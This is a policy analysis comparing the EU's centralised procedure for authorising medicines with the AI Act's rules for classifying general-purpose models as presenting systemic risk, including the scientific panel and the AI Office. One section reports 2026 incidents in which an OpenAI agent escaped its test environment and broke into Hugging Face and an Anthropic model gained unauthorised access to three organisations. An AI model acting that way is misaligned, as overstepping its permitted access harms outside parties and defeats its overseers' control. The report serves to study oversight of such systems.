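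In a rolling review, the assessors examine each batch of data as it becomes available, while the trials are still running. Each cycle ends with a list of questions, which the company can answer along with the next batch. Once the assessors have enough evidence, the company submits a formal application, and the assessors only have to review what is new. The method overlaps work that would normally happen in sequence, without lowering the standard of evidence or reducing the amount of reading.

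Rolling review also creates more work for the assessment teams, who have to reassess a changing file several times and may spend months on a product whose main trial then fails. EMA has largely kept it for emergencies, above all COVID-19.

### The first COVID-19 vaccine

BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine, Comirnaty, was the first that the EU authorised against COVID-19. It combined conditional authorisation with rolling review.

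The companies started the large efficacy stage of their trial on 27 July 2020. On 6 October EMA began its rolling review with the first batch of data, from laboratory studies. Neither the committee nor the companies yet knew whether the vaccine prevented disease. The companies announced a first efficacy result on 9 November and the final analysis on 18 November. BioNTech submitted the formal application on 30 November.

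EMA had planned to finish by 29 December. On 15 December it brought the committee's meeting forward to 21 December, saying that the company had sent additional data the previous evening. Germany's health minister had been calling publicly for a decision before Christmas. The new data are enough to explain the earlier date, but an outsider cannot tell how much the minister's pressure mattered.

On 21 December the CHMP recommended a conditional authorisation, and the Commission granted it the same day. Vaccination began across the EU on 27 December. The formal procedure had taken 21 days, and the whole assessment had taken 76 days from the first batch of data.

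The evidence was strong for an early authorisation. About 44,000 people took part in the trial, half of whom received a dummy injection. Among the roughly 36,000 in the main analysis, eight people in the vaccine group developed symptomatic COVID-19, compared with 162 in the other group, a reduction of about 95%. Assessors have much less to argue about with an effect this large than with the modest benefit of a drug such as Leqembi.

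Several conditions made the speed possible, and regulators controlled only some of them. The virus was spreading so widely that the trial collected its 170 cases in under four months. With less infection, the same trial might have taken far longer. Scientists had already worked on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses for years. Germany had given BioNTech up to €375 million, and the Commission agreed in November to buy up to 300 million doses, so the companies could build up production before they knew whether they would be allowed to sell the vaccine.

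The public authorities' preparation also saved time. EMA had assessors ready who had already read much of the file when the formal application arrived. Since June 2020, the Commission had planned to cut the period for consulting member states from 22 days to five and to accept the full translations of the product information after authorisation. The stage that normally takes up to 67 days took a few hours. Every layer remained in place, and the Commission still had to consult the governments before it signed.

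Even so, the United Kingdom and the United States allowed the vaccine before the EU did, on 2 and 11 December. Both used emergency powers that allow temporary supply, while the EU chose a marketing authorisation, which places the full set of legal duties on the company. The EU's choice delayed the vaccine by 19 days compared with the British one, in the middle of a winter wave of infections.

The speed also meant that less was known about the vaccine when it was authorised. Half of the participants had been followed for only about two months after their second dose, so nobody knew how long protection would last. There was little information on pregnant women or people with weakened immune systems, or on whether vaccinated people could still pass on the virus. The Commission required BioNTech to continue the trial for two years and to supply more data on manufacturing quality. It converted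 the authorisation to a standard one in October 2022.

Some harms appeared only after millions of people had received the vaccine. In July 2021 PRAC concluded that it could, in very rare cases, cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in younger men. The trial had about 22,000 people in each group, too few to detect so rare an effect, so a slower procedure would have delayed the vaccine without finding the problem. The EU therefore relied on monitoring after authorisation, as it did for the blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine.

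### The pharmaceutical reform

The EU has now shortened the ordinary timetable in law. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European research network for children's medicines, identifies the two acts as Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. The Regulation covers the centralised procedure and EMA, and the Directive sets out the general rules on medicines.

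The Commission proposed the reform in April 2023, Parliament adopted its position in April 2024 and the Council followed in June 2025, according to EMA (2026). The institutions reached a political agreement in December 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, more than three and a half years after the proposal.

As of December 2026, the reform is law, but most of it, apparently including the new assessment deadline, applies only from December 2028. *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the main exceptions. The rules on security of supply apply at once, as does a voucher that rewards companies for developing new antibiotics. The framework for "regulatory sandboxes" also applies at once. It lets the Commission, on EMA's recommendation, set tailored rules for an innovative product that does not fit the existing procedures, but each sandbox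 needs its own Commission decision.

The main change to the timetable cuts the scientific assessment by 30 days, to 180. The Commission also proposed in 2023 to shorten its own stage from 67 days to 46. In *EU-Arzneimittelreform* (2026), the Austrian industry association PHARMIG welcomes the faster assessment and notes that the reform also gives the PRIME scheme a basis in legislation, but complains that other parts of the package add duties that make investment harder to plan.

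EMA links the shorter deadline to a cut in its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, the CHMP and PRAC. The committees for advanced therapies, rare diseases and children's medicines will no longer be separate, and EMA promises the remaining two stronger support from outside experts and more representatives of patients and healthcare professionals. The change should help gene and cell therapies most, because two committees currently handle the same application. Applications for ordinary cancer drugs already go mainly through the CHMP and PRAC, so saving 30 days on them will have to come from changes in how the assessors work.

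For most companies the saving will be modest, since thirty days is about 7% of the current average. Companies' clock stops shortened by 46 days between 2022 and 2025 without any change in the law. If assessors have less time to read the dossier, they may also ask more questions or agree to longer pauses, and then the total time would not fall despite the shorter deadline.

### Delays from layers and delays from missing evidence

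The Commission's stage is the clearest delay caused by having several layers. It can add up to 67 days, about a sixth of the 2025 average, and normally nobody produces new scientific evidence during that time. Returned opinions and deadlocked votes can lengthen it, as they did for Leqembi, but few medicines face either. The CHMP's calendar also adds some delay, because the committee meets once a month and a report that just misses one meeting may wait for the next.

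Most of the 67 days could be cut. The Comirnaty decision took hours because the governments and the Commission had prepared for it and wanted the same result. The 67 days therefore reflect administrative habit more than the time a second layer needs, although a disputed medicine would need more of that time.

Missing evidence causes more delay than the Commission's decision. Clock stops averaged 159 days in 2025, more than twice the Commission's time limit. Companies also withdrew 20 applications that year, usually because the evidence was too weak to support an authorisation. Removing a decision layer would not supply the missing data, as the FDA's second review cycles show.

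The two kinds of delay are partly linked. A second national team or a peer reviewer may raise a question that a single team would have missed, and the company then needs weeks to answer it. Those weeks count as company time, although the extra review caused them. EMA's published averages do not separate time spent on such questions from time spent on those any competent assessor would have asked. If the question exposes a real gap in the evidence, the delay results from finding that gap before patients take the medicine.

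## How does the AI Act decide that a model presents systemic risk?

A general-purpose AI model needs no authorisation, so it goes on sale without the months of assessment that the CHMP gives a medicine. The company has to work out whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Article 51 of the AI Act defines the class and Article 52 sets out the procedure. Annex XIII lists the criteria that apply when the Commission itself puts a model in the class, and Article 90 lets a panel of scientists raise an alert.

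The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It gave the Commission's AI Office new powers over AI systems, the products that companies build around models, but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of the large-scale harms that the class is about: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

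### Capabilities and the compute threshold

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classed as presenting systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model.

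Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, to establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but it does not name a benchmark or a score. Its only numerical threshold is for the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

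One advantage of using compute as a test is that a company plans and pays for its computing power in advance, so it can know the figure before anyone can test the model. Counting operations also takes less judgement than testing, because test results depend on which tests are chosen and how hard the testers try to bring out an ability. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

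The compute threshold is an imperfect test because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold also covers more models that no longer match the most advanced ones.

Article 51 requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has mentioned adjusting the figure or adding further thresholds. Its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of outside experts on these questions from September 2024 to June 2025. The Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) lists six resulting reports,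 one of them on training compute. The July 2026 text still had the original figure.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. A company that has planned a training run above the threshold may therefore have to report the model before it is finished. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

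The company may add arguments that its model's specific characteristics should "exceptionally" keep it out of the class, and it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model counts as presenting systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the company's duties in the meantime.

It is less clear what the company has to prove. The wording of Article 52 concerns risk, since it allows for a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines focus on capabilities instead. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, a company must rely on its model's capabilities to show that the model presents no systemic risk. On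 that reading, a company could hardly get a very capable model out of the class by pointing to good safeguards. That seems the better rule, because the extra duties exist to make companies adopt safeguards and keep them working.

The system depends heavily on companies reporting themselves, since outsiders can usually only estimate how much computation a training run used. If the Commission discovers an unreported model that presents systemic risks, it can designate the model under Article 52. It has some ways of finding such models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers, and another for businesses that build on other companies' models.

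### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model that does not meet the capability condition if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that do. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision.

The first criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the official list, are the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation used in training. If the exact amount of computation is unknown, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. The next criteria are the types of input and output the model handles, such as text or images, and the results of capability tests, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use.

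The remaining criteria concern reach. The Commission looks at the number of registered users, and under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model could in principle qualify mainly because many businesses depend on it, even if it is less capable than the leading models.

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a passing score. Under Recital 111, the Commission should base its decision on an "overall assessment" of the criteria. This gives the Commission flexibility but makes designation harder to predict than classification under the compute threshold. The Commission can also amend the annex by delegated act.

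A company cannot ask for a reassessment until six months after the designation. Its request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may decline to reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

| | Entry by capabilities | Entry by designation |
|---|---|---|
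| Who starts the procedure | The company, within two weeks | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert |
| Test | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 operations | Equivalent capabilities or impact, on the Annex XIII criteria |
| Commission decision needed | No | Yes |
| How the company can object | Arguments submitted with the notification | Request for reassessment after six months |

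Article 52 allows reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. A company whose model entered the systemic-risk class by crossing the threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but the article gives it no later right to do so on the grounds that the state of the art has advanced. A model from 2024 could therefore stay in the class long after more capable models appear, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

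### Alerts from the scientific panel and a gap in Article 52

A "qualified alert" is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the AI Act created to advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or that the model meets the Article 51 conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model (point (b)).

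Article 52(4) mentions only alerts under point (a), although point (b) looks like the obvious basis for a designation. Article 51 refers to a qualified alert without specifying either ground. The legislature did not correct the mismatch in the 2026 amendments.

The omission may be a drafting slip, though it makes some sense. A model with high-impact capabilities is already in the class by law, so an alert under point (b) would mostly reveal a model that its maker had failed to report, which the Commission can designate under Article 52(1). However, nobody has to prove a concrete risk for a model to enter the class, and a model may pose one without being among the most capable or most widely used. An alert under point (a) therefore gives the Commission a reason to look at the model, but not necessarily grounds for designating it.

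In practice the gap probably matters little. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and nothing prevents it from using what it learned from an alert under point (b). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes alerts as able to lead to designation and does not distinguish between the two points. A company could still argue in court that the Commission had relied on the wrong kind of alert, so the Commission would be safer basing its decision on Annex XIII and describing the designation as made on its own initiative.

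The rules on what happens after an alert do not mention designation either. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, the AI Office evaluates the alert and decides whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It can request information, evaluate the model, or ask the company to take measures, including even restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. Any designation would apparently require a separate procedure.

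The AI Office has two weeks from when an alert is complete to process it. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until that information arrives. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it uses its powers, but it does not need the Board's agreement. The Regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert.

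### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appoints up to 60 members to the panel for renewable two-year terms after an open call. They serve in a personal capacity. During their term they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

The Regulation also allows the Commission to appoint at most three nationals of each EU member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It must appoint at least one from each country, provided that a suitable candidate has applied and the panel can still cover the necessary fields of expertise. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these 30 countries.

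In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, criticised the quotas before the Commission had chosen the members. He wrote that the member states had used their say over the Regulation to press for guaranteed seats. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use the exception. In his view, many earlier EU expert groups had consisted of AI generalists far removed from current technical work. He wanted evaluators who had tested models independently of the companies that make them, and younger researchers who would do the work themselves.

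The Commission applied the quotas almost completely. Its list of the 60 members, updated in November 2026, includes at least one national of every EU member state. Seven states, among them France, Germany and Poland, have the maximum of three, and 14 have one. Iceland and Norway have one each, and Liechtenstein has none. That makes 49 members from the quota countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 are nationals of Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States.

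The panel's membership is closer to what Zenner wanted than he had feared. It includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who co-founded Apollo Research and FAR.AI, organisations that test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. It is unclear from the list whether the members from small countries would have won their places without the quotas. If not, the quotas reduced the panel's expertise somewhat, but at most 29 of the 60 seats were used to meet the minimum.

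Zenner also discussed conflicts of interest, since the best researchers often have research grants from AI companies or contracts to test their models. He thought such ties acceptable as long as enough panel members had none and the panel was impartial as a group. The Court of Justice was stricter about medicines in the Hopveus case, where one member's conflict was enough to compromise the committee. A company that objected to a designation following an alert might ask the judges to apply the same standard.

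### How the panel reaches an alert

The Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair, may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task. Individual members can also start preparing an alert on their own initiative, so the panel does not depend on the AI Office to ask the right question. But the AI Office pays rapporteurs and contributors only for work it has requested, so these members would apparently be unpaid.

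The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat identifies and manages conflicts of interest, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt or change the rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. By November 2026 the members had nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish expert, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian, as vice-chair.

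The AI Office is a function of the Commission, not a separate agency. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a definition under which every reference to the office in the Act means the Commission. So the Commission receives the panel's alerts, selects the panel's members, provides the panel's staff and decides who works on the tasks it requests.

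An alert needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote. With 60 members, that means 31 votes in favour, so abstaining or not replying has the same effect as voting against. But the Regulation allows the panel to adopt a silence procedure, in which a member who does not object usually counts as agreeing. If the panel used one for alerts, the majority would be much easier to reach.

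Most members would probably have to vote without seeing the company's confidential documents. Only an appointed rapporteur can ask the AI Office to request information from a company for the panel, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise this. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot succeed without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, and it can refuse if the request is disproportionate or poses a security risk. If it agrees, it gives the rapporteur and the two contributors temporary access.

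These safeguards protect trade secrets, which for a leading AI model may be worth billions. They also mean that about 57 members must rely on what three colleagues can tell them without breaching confidentiality. Any three members can request a public hearing to gather more outside evidence. The panel may not need the documents to issue an alert, because it only requires "reason to suspect" a risk. Published test results or a known incident could be enough.

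### The AI Office's first requests

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for another year the Commission could not investigate or fine companies, so it depended on their cooperation (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, which had raised cybersecurity concerns, but had not granted access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

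Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access by June, and that 40 AI Office staff were working on AI safety at the time. The amended Act now requires the office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

The Commission took applications for the panel from June to September 2025, and *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026. The AI Office's new powers took effect on 2 August, and the office sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

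Mätzler dates those requests to 24 August, while a legal commentary on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers and seems to have seen the requests, which makes the earlier date more credible for at least some of them. Both dates could be right if the office sent the requests in batches.

The accounts also differ on who received which questions. Mondaq describes two sets. One asked an undisclosed number of developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data, because they had not published the summaries of training content that the Act requires and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, instead describes the Commission reviewing answers about safety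 and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It may have merged the two sets. Mätzler does not describe separate sets, but reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in early September that the requests had not gone to every provider. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) quotes her explanation that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. Neither she nor the Commission named the recipients.

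A request for information is a preliminary step and does not imply that the company has broken the law. According to the commentary on Mondaq, a model provider that does not answer, or answers misleadingly, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The AI Office's most prominent inquiry concerns events from before the Office had any powers. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official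 saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the panel. The members discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

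Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the two incidents, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests. Her outlet had not verified the report, but the Commission later confirmed the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, states that the panel had contributed questions to the requests since the October meeting. The AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security practices.

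The panel first visibly influenced enforcement without issuing an alert. The AI Office already knew about the incidents and could use its powers on its own initiative, so the experts helped by improving its questions. This may become their usual role, since it requires neither a majority vote nor a formal finding. But such informal help leaves less of a public record than a reasoned alert would. The Commission published the subjects of the questions but not the panel's assessment of the incidents.

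The panel, appointed six months earlier, held its second regular meeting on 23 November, in Brussels and online. It was the first meeting that members could attend in person. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and on where it needed scientific advice. The members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

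### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The inquiry also raises the question of when the systemic-risk rules begin to apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and lawyers have argued that incidents during tests therefore fall outside the Act. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. This is a broad reading, because the Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission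 might have a better argument in the sentence about real-world testing, if a court accepted that an unplanned escape counts as such a test. The inquiry could produce the first court case on this point.

Whether the Act applies to development also affects classification. A company has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be long before the model goes on sale. But if the Act does not apply to development, the company could argue that it has nothing to notify until release. Virkkunen seems to disagree, since Arab48 reports her as saying that the rules cover the life cycle of models. The period before release may be the most dangerous, since developers test new capabilities then and may decide never to release the model.

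### No public alert, designation or list

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any designation or qualified alert. Its page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the special meeting but no alert, and its account of the November meeting mentions neither an alert nor a designation. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. Its online guide to Article 52 links to the guidelines on the scope of the obligations but not to a list.

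The lack of public reports is stronger evidence about designations than about alerts. A designation is a formal decision that the company could challenge in court, and the model should appear on the public list. An alert might stay unpublished for some time. The Regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain trade secrets or touch on the EU's strategic interests, but it does not explicitly mention alerts.

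The class may contain models even though the list is missing. If the AI Office sent extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports, it must have known which companies to ask, presumably from their notifications. Article 52 sets no date for publishing the list and allows the Commission to protect confidential information, though a model's name alone seems unlikely to be a trade secret.

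Without a published list, outsiders can only guess which models are classed as presenting systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter for makers of the most advanced models, but signing does not mean that a particular model is in the class. Nobody outside the Commission can check whether a company has failed to report a model, or whether the Commission has accepted a company's argument that its model should stay out.

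## Which layers of the medicines procedure does the AI Act have, and which does it lack?

The table compares the centralised procedure for a new medicine with the AI Act's rules for classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. In both, the Commission takes the binding decision and can draw on a body of independent scientists. The steps around that decision differ much more.

| Layer | New medicine | General-purpose model |
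|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | The company, in its application | The company, in its notification or its answers to the AI Office, which can also test the model |
| Who assesses it first | The rapporteur's national team | The AI Office |
| Does a second team check? | Yes, the co-rapporteur's team, followed by peer reviewers | The Act does not require one |
| Who gives the scientific view | The CHMP, on every application that the company does not withdraw | The scientific panel, if it issues an alert or the AI Office asks for advice |
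| Must the decider explain a departure? | Yes, in detail, to the member states and the company | No, the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons |
| Do member states vote? | Yes, by qualified majority | No, the Commission only informs the AI Board before it acts on an alert |
| Deadline | 210 days for the opinion and 67 for the decision, without clock stops | Two weeks to process an alert, none for a designation or for answering a company's objections |
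| What holds while nobody has decided | The medicine stays off the market | The company can sell the model, with the extra duties if it is above the compute threshold |
| Appeal | Re-examination by the CHMP, then the EU courts | Reassessment by the Commission from six months after a designation, and the EU courts |

### Who pushes for a decision

No company may sell a new medicine before the Commission authorises it, so every month of delay costs the applicant money. Applicants therefore press for a decision, and they can sue if the Commission avoids making one, as the maker of Orphacol did in 2012.

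An AI company does not need a decision before it sells a model, and a designation only adds to its duties, so it gains nothing by hurrying the Commission. Competitors and members of the public would probably lack standing to sue over a missing designation. A member state could sue, but it would be hard to argue that the Commission was obliged to designate a model, because Article 52 says only that it "may" do so.

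The compute threshold solves part of this problem, because above it the company has to persuade the authority, as a medicine's maker does. Below it, the Commission has to make the case that a model has high-impact capabilities, unless the company concedes this. If neither happens, the model stays outside the class.

In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) expected the makers of models below the threshold to contest their classification most actively. Zalando and Amazon had contested theirs when the Commission classed them as very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. Novelli and colleagues also worried that rich companies could use the courts to postpone the stricter rules. But a lawsuit does not by itself suspend an EU decision, so a company would need an interim order like the one that briefly kept Ocaliva's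 authorisation in force.

### A panel that may stay silent

The CHMP has to give an opinion on a medicine whether or not its members take an interest in it. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the scientific panel "may" send an alert if it suspects a risk, and the Commission "may" then use its powers. No step in the classification requires the panel to act. If it issues no alert, outsiders cannot tell whether its members examined a model and found it harmless, failed to reach a majority, or never looked at it.

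Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the Act's first year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for ten of those twelve months.

The experts have a guaranteed role only if the AI Office decides to act on an alert. The European Commission's 2025 Regulation on the panel then requires the secretariat to appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the next steps. The whole panel does not vote on that advice, and the Regulation does not require the Commission to explain a decision not to follow it.

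The same Regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. It does not require reasons for closing an alert. A designation would need reasons, as any binding EU decision does, so a decision not to act is the most likely to go unexplained. In the medicines procedure, the Commission must justify departing from the committee's opinion, whether it grants or refuses authorisation, but such a rule has little effect where no committee has given an opinion.

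### One institution assesses and decides

The AI Office has no legal personality and cannot issue binding decisions, as Novelli and colleagues explain. It is part of the Commission's digital policy department, whose management plan guides its priorities and resources, and it helps prepare the decisions the Commission adopts. The people who evaluate a model therefore work in the same hierarchy as those who decide about it. For a medicine, the assessors work for national agencies and the committee sits at a separate EU agency.

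As a result, there is no scientific opinion to compare with the decision. EMA publishes the CHMP's opinion, so anyone can see whether the Commission followed it. If the AI Office's engineers thought that a model belonged in the class and their superiors disagreed, the dispute could stay inside the Commission and never be counted as an override. Novelli and colleagues warn that this opacity could also weaken appeals, because a company or a court may not be able to reconstruct how the office shaped a decision. EU law on access to documents lets the Commission withhold papers if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, and Novelli and colleagues want it to read that exception narrowly for the AI Office.

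The Act does not require a second public assessment either. The closest equivalent is the outside evaluator, an organisation that tests a systemic-risk model for its provider. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In July 2026 the Office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations. The evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risks and be managerially, financially and operationally independent of the provider.

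Good scores would make the companies' evidence more reliable. But an outside evaluator checks the companies' tests, not the conclusions the AI Office draws from them, so it can't replace a co-rapporteur.

The AI Office can also commission its own evaluation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a power to demand access to a model, including its source code, and to appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators. Their role would be close to a rapporteur's. Before appointing a member, the Commission must consider whether the appointment would affect their impartiality in work they are already doing for the panel. If so, it must give that work to someone else. EMA has a similar rule for experts who advised on a medicine's trials.

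Christoph also points out that a company can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make them legally binding and declare that no further action is needed. He compares this with competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct. The conditions on a medicine usually come from the committee's published opinion. AI commitments could be just as strict, but the Commission would negotiate them with the company, possibly without any view from the panel.

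### Governments without a vote

The AI Board has no vote on designation, because Article 52 gives the decision to the Commission alone. Novelli and colleagues describe the Board as an advisory body, which can gather the member states' views on alerts. It cannot issue binding decisions in disputes between national authorities, as the European Data Protection Board can in privacy law.

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the Act's enforcement a hybrid of national and Commission powers. That is true of the Act as a whole, because national authorities supervise most high-risk AI systems, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

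Governments have a say over the Regulation on the panel, and the Council can block changes to the threshold or the criteria. Governments can therefore influence the general rules, but not the decision on whether a particular model meets them.

Judging by medicines, the government vote that the AI Act lacks would seldom change a result. Governments rarely object to a draft, and Leqembi was authorised despite their deadlocks. The vote mattered most over Orphacol, when the Commission wanted to depart from the scientists' advice and governments twice refused to let it. If the AI Office closed an alert, governments would have no draft to reject, so even a vote on designations would not provide that check.

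### The case for the simpler design

The strongest argument for the AI Act's design is that the clearest cases need no committee. A company can count its training operations to see whether the presumption applies, and if so, its duties begin without a vote or an opinion. Assessors spend most of the months they work on a medicine weighing its benefits against its harms, which applying the threshold does not require.

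A wrong classification also does less damage than a wrong authorisation. If the Commission wrongly designates a model, the company does some unnecessary testing and reporting. A mistake about a medicine can injure patients or deprive them of a treatment. That is a reason to spend less effort on classification, although the argument is weaker when the Commission fails to designate a dangerous model.

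AI developers also replace their models quickly. A committee working at the CHMP's pace might give its opinion on a model that already had a successor. Having a single decider also leaves less room for a dispute like the one over Banco Popular, about which body really made the decision.

The Commission has not announced a designation, so how fast a single decider works in practice is unknown. Its enforcement of the DSA against the largest platforms, where it also acts alone, is a mixed precedent. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. The infringement decision followed only in December 2025, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel. Classifying a model should take less work than proving an infringement, but the AI Act sets no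 deadline for the Commission to do so.

A single decision-maker also has to find its own staff, whereas EMA draws on the expertise of hundreds of assessors from national agencies. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### How independent are the AI Office and the panel?

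The Commission appoints and staffs the panel, and it can dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality. No single institution has that much influence over the CHMP, whose members come from 27 governments.

The panel is otherwise well protected. Unlike many CHMP members, its members do not work for the agencies that carry out the assessment, and they can start an alert without permission. Zenner and Koomen (2026) warn in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that regulators without enough technical staff come to rely on outside experts with undisclosed ties to industry. The panel's rules on contracts and declarations of interest address this danger.

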